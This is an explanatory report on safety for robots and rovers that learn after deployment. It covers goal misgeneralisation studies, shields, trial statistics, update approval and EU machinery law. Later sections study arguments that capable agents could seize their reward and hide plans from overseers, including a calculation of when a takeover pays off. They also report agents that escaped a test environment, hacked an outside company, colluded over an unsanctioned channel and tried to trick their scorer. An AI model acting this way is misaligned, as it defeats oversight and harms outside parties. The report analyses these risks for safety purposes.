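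The regret-based methods add an adversary, a program that keeps the levels on which the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains the agent on them. The simpler version only reuses levels that have already come up, while ACCEL, the more advanced one, also makes small random edits to them. When separating levels made up 1% of the training distribution, every regret-based method generalised correctly in Cheese in the Corner, but ordinary training did not.

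Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score on each map. In one set of tests, an algorithm calculated this score exactly for every maze. Using these scores, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. A rover team is unlikely to have such an algorithm for driving over sand.

The practical alternative is to estimate the best possible score on a map as the highest the agent has achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. In the separating levels, chests were scarce and the agent rarely got a high score by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, which made the regret look small, and the adversary passed over the levels the agent most needed to train on.

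The methods also failed when separating levels were too rare for the adversary to find. In the main tests, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL was able to prevent the problem even when the original training set contained no separating levels. So the adversary can work without information about the wrong goal, but its edits must be able to change the features that make a level separating.

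### Predicting the goal from the training history

If designers can't prevent every unintended goal, it would help to predict which ones an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. They trained 108 agents, some on one object and others on two in sequence, and another 190 with variations that included distracting objects.

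Each agent then faced 276 test environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score. These scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the clear cases among the remaining pairs.

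Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still chose blue or diamond-shaped objects much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent developed a stronger preference for red and learned less about the new shape. Further training erased the racing drone's skill on earlier tracks, but these results suggest that it does not reliably erase an earlier goal.

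Brown and Young's prediction method simulates how training changes the value of each object. An object's value is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where $\phi$ lists its colour and shape, $w$ holds ten numbers that training changes, and $S$ describes how strongly the network responds to each feature. The predicted chance of reaching object $a$ when object $b$ is also present is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

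where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The same 57 fitted parameters serve all 298 agents.

This model predicted the preferred object from the training history alone in 87.71% of clear cases. A version that used only the last training stage was correct in 77.28%. The order of the stages added very little, as a version that ignored it was correct in 87.10%. The full model's accuracy fell to 79.03% on a stricter measure that left out the chance of reaching neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 on training histories it had not been fitted to.

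This is promising, but the study used one learning algorithm, one type of network and one type of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. The objects had just two features each, while a rover's surroundings have far more, and nobody has a list of them.

### Rovers

As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of goal misgeneralisation on a field robot. The closest case is probably the pavement robots trained only on local data, which tended to repeat a learned route whatever goal they were given. But they learned by imitation and often needed a person to step in, so they may have just memorised the route.

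The rover policies described so far are less exposed to this problem than the CoinRun agent. The Leo Rover's controller receives the target's coordinates directly, and the target kept moving during training, so the controller could not learn to head for a landmark instead. ERNEST follows a route that people have laid out. The risk is greater for a robot that has to recognise its goal from camera images or that chooses its own intermediate goals. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most planners that generate their own targets treat them as reachable, even when they are impossible.

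Long missions add another risk, because an agent can change its own surroundings. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields earned no reward but destroyed any monster that hit the agent. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training in 100-step episodes fixed this. Another of their agents kept learning throughout its run. It became good at chopping down trees and usually cleared the whole forest before it learned to leave enough trees for regrowth. If trees couldn't regrow once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

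Testers need more than a success rate to tell whether a robot is pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a rescue robot trains in simulated mine tunnels to reach a trapped miner's beacon, and the simulator always puts the beacon at a dead end. The robot learns to drive to dead ends. In 70 of 100 real tunnels, the beacon lies on the way to the dead end, so the robot succeeds in those 70 without looking for it. A second robot looks for the beacon every time but gets stuck in 30 tunnels, so it also scores 70%. Better driving would help only the second robot.

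If every test tunnel had its beacon at the dead end, the first robot would score 100%. To reveal that it was pursuing the wrong goal, testers would have to move the beacon within the same tunnel and record where the robot goes, including when it fails. The farm rover's lunar test did move the goal, but the paper doesn't break down how the failed runs ended, so readers can't tell whether any of those rovers drove competently to the wrong place.

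## How can an agent that keeps learning be kept safe and certified?

A rover that learns on site has to try actions whose results it can't predict well, and some mistakes can't be undone. Learning also changes the rover's software, so tests that engineers ran before an update may not predict how it behaves afterwards. This applies to checks for goal misgeneralisation as well as tests of its driving.

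### Why a limit on average cost is not enough

A common way to build safety into reinforcement learning is to give the agent a cost signal alongside its reward. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

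Here $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a drive incurs a single cost of 1 at the moment the rover gets permanently stuck, and the limit is 0.01. Without discounting, the constraint allows a policy that gets stuck on one drive in a hundred. The chance of losing the rover within 100 drives is then

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Discounting makes this worse. ERNEST acts twice a second, so it reaches step 500 after about four minutes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, getting stuck at that step counts as a cost of only 0.0066, so a policy that got stuck there on every drive would still satisfy the limit.

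NASA's rover Spirit had driven on Mars for more than five years when it became permanently stuck in soft soil. The average harm per drive was tiny, so Spirit could have met a limit on average harm and still got stuck. Lowering the limit reduces this risk, and setting it to zero removes the risk in theory, but the rover might then never move, because almost any drive over unfamiliar soil carries some risk.

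The constraint also usually applies only to the final policy, not to the attempts made during training. Those attempts are harmless in simulation, but on site they can trap the rover, as some of TERRA's early trials did.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, uses a stricter constraint. Every version of the robot has to stay within a safe set, so many good days can't make up for a rare disaster. Somebody then has to determine which versions are safe.

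### Shields and fallback controllers

A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts where the action could lead, with a margin for error.
3. If the robot could still recover from every plausible outcome, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the shield substitutes a safer action or hands over to a fallback controller, which may do nothing more than stop the robot.

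Some shields use a control barrier function, $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The shield accepts an action only if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

For a rover approaching a boulder, $h$ could be the distance to the boulder minus the rover's stopping distance. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each step may reduce $h$ by at most a fifth of its current value, so $h$ never reaches zero.

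This works only if the shield uses the right stopping distance. In the earlier example, the farm rover's stopping distance from 1 m/s was 0.11 metres on Earth and 0.69 on the Moon. If its shield were still set for Earth's gravity, the rover would start braking 0.11 metres from a lunar boulder and hit it at about 0.91 m/s. The shield also has to account for uncertainty about friction. If the friction coefficient on the Moon could be as low as 0.2 instead of 0.45, the shield has to allow 1.54 metres, and the rover might hardly be able to move in a cluttered place.

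Shields can adjust their margins as the robot gathers data. Nguyen and colleagues describe a barrier function that a robot learns during operation from samples of safe behaviour, using a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Another method widens the margin around a person's hand when the hand's next movement is hard to predict. Soft soil is difficult for such methods because collecting the most informative sample may trap the rover.

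Perseverance already has hand-engineered safeguards of both types. ACE works like a shield when it rejects a path, and fault protection stops the drive when something goes wrong. ACE checks the ground's shape but not its strength, so it couldn't have recognised the loose soil at Summerland Trail, where the rover depended on its fallback of stopping.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a rover sliding down a slope may keep sliding. Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeFall, which runs a fall predictor beside a humanoid's main controller. When a fall becomes unavoidable, a separate policy takes over to protect the robot's vulnerable parts. The team tested SafeFall on a full-sized humanoid by pulling the robot over with a rope at 3 m/s.

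Engineers can also put the barrier function into training instead of running it as a separate program. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a runtime shield. If a robot keeps learning, however, a later update can weaken whatever caution the training produced. Nguyen and colleagues favour keeping an interpretable, physics-based component outside the learned policy. They cite a G1 that combined a rule-based foothold planner with learned control and crossed a beam 0.2 metres wide twenty times without failing.

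### How many trials are enough?

Twenty successes in a row are compatible with quite a high failure rate. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
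| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one trial fails, engineers need 473 trials instead of 299 to reach a 1% bound on the risk of failure. Even a 1% risk may be too high, since a 1% chance of losing the rover on each drive gives a 63% chance of losing it within 100 drives.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Ten climbs up one prepared slope share the same soil and moisture, so they may provide much less evidence than ten climbs up different slopes.

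It also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. Suppose a rover always succeeds on firm ground and always gets stuck in sand, and 5% of its drives will cross sand. After 299 successful tests on firm ground, the calculation gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but the true rate is 5%.

A learning agent breaks a third assumption, that the policy stays the same. TERRA corrects its world model after every action, so no version lasts for a whole trial, let alone 299 trials. Engineers can get around this by testing the learning procedure instead of the policy. Each trial then starts from the same saved software and includes all the learning that follows, as TERRA's 100 simulated repetitions did. The resulting bound applies to learning runs of that length on that type of ground, but not to what the rover will do after another month of learning somewhere else.

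### What a certificate can certify

Counting successes ignores most of what happens during a trial. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a check on every step. They study families of tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states, with the start or goal shifting in a regular way from one task to the next. A planner supplies good and bad example runs from the first few tasks. A neural network, the certificate, then learns to assign a number $C(s,i)$ to each state $s$ in task $i$, under four conditions:

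- $C$ is zero or higher at every safe state in the example runs.
- $C$ falls by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at each step until the goal.
- $C$ is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
- $C$ is negative at every unsafe state.

Suppose $C$ starts at 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Since $C$ can't fall below zero along the run, the run must reach its goal within 20 steps. It can't pass through an unsafe state either, because $C$ would be negative there. This is essentially the paper's proof that every example run succeeds if a valid certificate exists for it. The proof doesn't use the third condition, and it covers only the example runs.

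Subramanian and colleagues compare agents by running them on new tasks and counting how often their states break the conditions. They trained agents on 5 tasks and tested them on 15 others in a simulated car environment, and trained on 4 and tested on 6 with two simulated robot arms. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Most agents did badly when there were obstacles, and in some runs over 90% of the states were violations. The scoring guarantees some of the link between violations and failure, because every step after a collision counts as a violation, so an agent that crashes early scores badly on both measures.

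The certificate's main advantage is that it can show where a run started to go wrong, but it doesn't prove that a policy will succeed on a new task or put a bound on the failure rate. It also assumes that every task has the same physics, with no randomness, which rules out a move to new soil. It might penalise caution too. A rover that backs out of soft ground moves away from its goal for a while, and the certificate may well count that as a violation unless the example runs include similar retreats.

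### Approving updates instead of actions

Shields check one action at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose checking each change to a robot's software before it takes effect. They separate a fast loop, in which the robot acts with fixed software, from a slow one, lasting hours to months, in which updates accumulate. Each proposed update has to pass a series of checks, with the cheapest first:

1. A trust region limits how large the change can be. The limit is tighter when the effects are uncertain.
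2. A verification gate tries out the updated robot in a physics simulator or a learned world model.
3. A monotonicity check rejects any update that makes a protected safety skill worse.
4. An alignment check compares the robot's objectives with what its operators want.

Throughout, people keep the power to pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical components.

The monotonicity check matters because an update can improve a robot's average performance and still make it more dangerous. Suppose an update raises a rover's success rate on slopes from 60% to 90% and on sand ripples from 50% to 80%, but lowers its success at stopping before a drop from 100% to 80%. The average rises from 70% to 83%, yet the check should reject the update. Ten tests might not detect the loss, because a rover that stops correctly 80% of the time will pass all ten about 11% of the time.

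Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces such a check, and the full sequence is a proposal that nobody has tested on a robot. They also warn that verification depends on an accurate model of the robot's body. If a rover's wheels wear down and the simulator still models new ones, an update may pass in simulation but fail on the rover.

TERRA has a few of the necessary features. It confines its corrections to add-on modules, so engineers could remove the modules and return to the model they tested. But it makes corrections far too often for anyone to test each one in simulation. A workable compromise might be to let the modules change freely while a fixed shield checks the rover's actions, and to require approval before any change becomes permanent. Approval can't replace the action checks, because restoring old software won't free a rover that is already buried.

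### Learning from harmless experience

An agent can become less safe even if nothing bad happens while it learns. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models that stored lessons from completed tasks and retrieved the most relevant ones for each new task. The models' weights never changed, and all the lessons came from harmless tasks. The researchers then measured how often the models carried out harmful instructions.

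All seven models became less safe on all three sets of tests, two involving websites and one involving household tasks in a simulator. These are the percentages of harmful household instructions that five of the models carried out when they stored new lessons as they worked:

| Model | No stored lessons | Longer prompt, no lessons | With stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
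| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

To test the effect of prompt length, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra general instructions of the same length. The rates stayed close to the originals or fell, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the content of the lessons, which describe how to get things done but rarely when to refuse. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents even less safe.

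Part of the increase reflects greater competence rather than weaker caution. The researchers examined household cases that had gone from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly corrected the format of the answer. Before the lessons, the agent had failed to carry out the harmful task because it couldn't write a valid command.

The finding applies most directly to robots that take instructions through a language model. The household tests are the closest evidence, but they used a simulator and models from 2025 or earlier. The finding hardly applies to a controller like ERNEST's, which receives no instructions and so has none to refuse. TERRA also changes a model's weights and learns from both failed and successful climbs.

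A weaker version of the problem could still affect a rover planner. A language model that planned routes from a memory of successful drives would have many examples of how to proceed but few of when to turn back. Adding records of abandoned drives might help, but it could also make the planner turn back too often. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals to the agents' memories, the agents became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks.

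Bad lessons can also be hard to remove. In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found plenty of work on blocking unsafe influences but little on repairing what an agent has already derived from them. If a planner has summarised a misleading record and used the summary in later plans, deleting the original record isn't enough. Chen and colleagues recommend testing the agent again after it resumes learning to see whether the problem returns.

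### What European law requires

The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and has provisions for machines that keep learning, under the term "self-evolving behaviour". It would matter for mining robots and some farm robots, but it excludes agricultural tractors and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

Under this regulation, manufacturers must obtain an independent assessment of any self-evolving component that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function, according to the European Parliament's summary. The same applies to such a system built into a machine. On that wording, a shield that learns its own limits would need an independent assessment. A policy that only learns to climb better might not, if a separate, fixed shield provides the protection, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep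 the shield separate from the policy.

The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution. This is awkward for on-site learning, which is most useful for problems that designers did not foresee. Later changes count as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them and they create or increase a risk that calls for new protective measures. Planned learning would therefore not normally count, however many updates it involves.

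The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. As adopted in 2024, it does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented in advance. It also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

An EU amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery under the amendment, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules. These should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, and will include monitoring products after sale and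 reporting serious incidents. The provisions on self-evolving machinery could therefore be in force for a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements are.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that existing robot standards are written for machines whose behaviour is fixed when they are certified. Similarly, JPL checked a finished set of commands for the AI-planned drives in December 2025, a procedure that would not work for software that kept changing during the drive.

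## Are broad, adaptive agents more dangerous than narrow ones?

Software that keeps learning is harder to check than fixed software, but the harm an agent could do also depends on how many kinds of task it can perform, how far ahead it plans and what it is free to do. An agent can have any of these properties without the others, and each adds a different risk:

| Property | Risk it adds | A rover controller such as ERNEST's |
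|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Skills learned for one purpose, such as writing code, can serve another | Drives over several kinds of ground and does nothing else |
| Adaptation | Behaviour drifts away from what engineers tested | The first version is fixed, while TERRA corrects its motion model on site |
| Planning horizon | The agent can accept a loss now for a larger gain later | TERRA looks five seconds ahead |
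| Freedom to act | A bad plan takes effect before anyone can stop it | Sets a forward speed and moves two suspension joints |

Claude, which planned two of Perseverance's drives, can do a very broad range of tasks, but engineers checked its commands before the rover moved. TERRA adapts within minutes, but only to improve its driving.

A system's effects can extend well beyond the actions it carries out itself, because people may act on its output. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which proposes regulating agents by how far they operate autonomously, describes a legal team that submitted a court filing containing cases ChatGPT had made up.

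A controller with three outputs can still run somebody over, but it can't copy itself, mislead its operators or break into another computer. The most serious arguments that advanced agents are dangerous depend on abilities like those.

### Why a capable planner might secure its reward

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues warn about what they call long-term planning agents. They want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable ones and to control the resources needed to build them, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the institute where Cohen is a research fellow.

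The central idea is older. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) argues that a reinforcement learning agent that took over the world could interfere with its own reward and keep it at the maximum. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, develop the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. The agent acts to maximise its expected reward over the long term.
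2. Its reward is a number in a computer's memory, and that computer is part of the world the agent can affect.
3. If the agent understands this, it can expect more reward from controlling the number than from doing its job.
4. People would stop it if they could, so it has a reason to hide its plan until it is powerful enough to keep them out.

Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a trained bear that grows strong enough to take the fish from its trainer's hand. The argument requires neither malice nor a mistake in the reward the designers chose.

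The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of an earlier paper by Cohen and others, goes further and describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food. This step is weaker because an agent that already controls its reward has little left to gain. If its control is 99.9% secure, all the energy on Earth can raise its expected reward by only about 0.1%. A strict maximiser would still take the energy if doing so had no downside, but Bengio and colleagues themselves note that agents don't need to find the best plan in practice.

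### Do trained policies pursue reward?

The first step of the argument is the most disputed. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the agent need not seek reward for its own sake.

The experiments on goal misgeneralisation support this objection. The CoinRun agent and Shah and colleagues' bot-following agent both pursued something that had accompanied reward in training, even when doing so no longer led to reward.

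There is also a more abstract argument that capable agents will be maximisers. Bales explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that unless an agent maximises expected utility, somebody could supposedly offer it a series of trades that guarantees a loss. A sophisticated system would probably avoid such losses, and so would probably behave like a maximiser. But even if this is right, it doesn't determine what the agent maximises. For example, a rover that always drove to the far corner of a map could be maximising its time there.

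The objection is less reassuring for agents that adapt using reward. An in-context agent may have to work out from its recent rewards what a new task requires. If it trains on enough different tasks, finding out where reward comes from becomes a useful general skill, and a sufficiently knowledgeable agent might trace the reward to the computer that records it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that advanced AI systems can carry out weak forms of reward tampering, although only in scenarios researchers had engineered.

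An agent that doesn't pursue reward can also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve most long-term goals once it is off. The objection is therefore a reason to think agents are less likely to seize their reward, but it doesn't remove the wider concern about capable agents with long-term goals.

### What a rover would have to know

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that would lead a system to resist its off-switch. The system would have to know that it is a computer with an off-switch and that its goals are less likely to be achieved if it is off. It would also have to choose its actions by working backwards from its goals.

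ERNEST's first controller has none of this knowledge. Its inputs describe the rover's body, its path and the ground, but not its computer or its operators. The Leo Rover's policy doesn't receive a reward while it drives, so it has no reward signal to take control of.

TERRA is closer to the agent in the argument, because it searches for plans with a high predicted reward and calculates the actual reward on site. If a certain jerky movement made the rover overestimate its speed, TERRA could learn to predict a high reward for that movement and repeat it without getting anywhere. This crude way of gaming the reward would require no understanding of computers, and engineers could detect it by measuring the rover's motion independently.

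### How far ahead a takeover has to pay

Gaining control would take time and might fail, so it benefits only an agent that gives enough weight to the future. Suppose ordinary work earns a reward of $r$ per step, where the maximum is 1. An attempt to gain control earns nothing for $n$ steps. It then succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1 at every later step, or fails and earns nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the attempt is worth $p\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ and ordinary work is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, so the attempt is better when

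$$p\,\gamma^n > r$$

If $r = 0.5$, $p = 0.9$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the left side is about 0.00004, so the agent should keep working. If $\gamma$ is instead 0.99999, the left side is about 0.89, and the agent should try to gain control. If ordinary work already earned $r = 0.95$, the attempt would not be worthwhile at any discount factor, because its chance of success is only 0.9.

TERRA uses a discount factor of 0.99 and ignores everything after ten half-second steps, so it would gain nothing from a thousand-step plan. But a mission planner that made one decision a day, with the same discount factor and no cutoff, would still give considerable weight to a reward a hundred days away. Engineers who want to limit an agent's horizon therefore need to consider the length of each step as well as the discount factor.

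Training that rewards only short-term results might not be a complete safeguard. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant expects hidden power-seeking only if it pays off within the period that training rewards. Another worries that such training could accidentally produce long-term desires. The first agrees that this is possible but objects to treating it as inevitable.

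A long horizon also makes testing harder, which is part of Cohen and colleagues' case for a ban. Developers need to know whether a system would bypass human control, but a realistic test might give it the chance to. Hundreds of successful trials would be weak evidence of safety, because a capable agent could have a reason to behave well until it had a real chance of bypassing control. ERNEST's controller doesn't raise this problem because it has no information about whether it is in a test.

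### Systems that predict but do not act

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world and goal-directedness. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have a greatly restricted ability to act and no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each theory is. Another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct.

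A rover team could use such a system to estimate how likely a route is to trap the rover, then decide themselves whether to take it. The system could also block another agent's actions when their estimated probability of harm is too high. This resembles the shields described earlier, but it would cover many more kinds of harm.

However, a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could repeatedly ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out its answers and report back the results. TERRA already works this way on a small scale, because its planner uses a model that only makes predictions as part of a driving agent.

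The proposal therefore suits decisions that people have time to make, such as choosing tomorrow's route, but not steering around rocks on Mars. It is a research plan, and the paper doesn't measure how well a finished system would work.

### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers another alternative to a single broad agent. He argues that many separate services, each with a bounded task, could together provide very general capabilities. Developers could add a service for a new need without giving any one system long-term goals and wide freedom to act.

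Perseverance is organised somewhat like this, with separate components for scheduling, choosing paths, checking them and turning the wheels. A robot for mines could perhaps use the same path-checker with a new route planner. But somebody has to build and test each new service, whereas a broad agent might attempt an unfamiliar task straight away.

Bengio and colleagues partly support this approach. They argue that a narrow system with no expertise in areas such as persuasion or hacking could not escape human control by itself, even if it were superhuman in its own field. But they warn that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude, or one might create a more capable version of itself.

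The risk of collusion between services depends on what they can do and what they can communicate. ACE only evaluates the paths that ENav gives it, so the two have almost no opportunity to collude. Language-model agents that could exchange messages and run code would have far more.

### Software agents that exceeded their scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their assigned test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an outside company. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned communication channel, although each was supposed to work separately. They also coordinated attempts over several days to trick the program that scored their work.

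This is much stronger evidence for the concern than a thought experiment, because the agents interfered with the process that judged them. It also shows that separating agents in the design doesn't ensure they stay separate. But it doesn't show that they planned to secure a reward permanently or to prevent people from switching them off.

It also doesn't show that field robots behave this way. The OpenAI agents could write code and act on other computers, which a wheel controller can't do. Much of the recent work on governing agents also concerns this kind of software. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* focuses on agents built around language models, and *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) attributes the recent excitement about agents to progress in those models.

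The distinction would matter less if engineers gave a language-model agent control of a robot, access to the robot's software and a network connection, because the agent could then affect much more than the motors.

### Unreliable machines are the nearer danger

A field robot can hurt people even if it has no unintended aim. Ward and colleagues describe, for example, the danger of a robot that applies its model of pavement to ice.

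Suppose the robot is travelling at 5 metres per second towards a worker 5 metres away. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, as its model predicts, it could stop in about 1.6 metres. If the coefficient is really 0.1, it needs 12.7 metres and will hit the worker at about 3.9 metres per second even if it brakes immediately.

For the robots in this report, failure to cope with new ground is the danger that deserves most of the attention. Such failures are well documented, whereas none of the experiments has shown a field robot trying to secure its reward or resist its operators.

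Poor generalisation also limits long-term planning. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing irrecoverably at each step, it has only about a 0.004% chance of completing a thousand steps. In the calculation above, this risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. Better generalisation would make a field robot safer to work beside, but it would also make longer plans more likely to succeed. This is a small concern for a wheel controller, but a much larger one for a broad agent with access to other computers.

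### Military use

A robot that works as intended can still be dangerous if its operators intend harm. Ward and colleagues name space exploration and disaster response as uses for their adaptive driving method, and one of the researchers is also affiliated with the US Army's DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory. Better driving on unfamiliar ground could help a military vehicle as well as a rescue robot, though the affiliation doesn't show that the Army plans to use the method.

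The four properties matter less here, because even a narrow, fixed controller can drive an armed vehicle. Better reliability might reduce accidents, but it could also make the vehicle a more effective weapon. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent for military purposes. They call for security measures and legal restrictions as well as technical guardrails.
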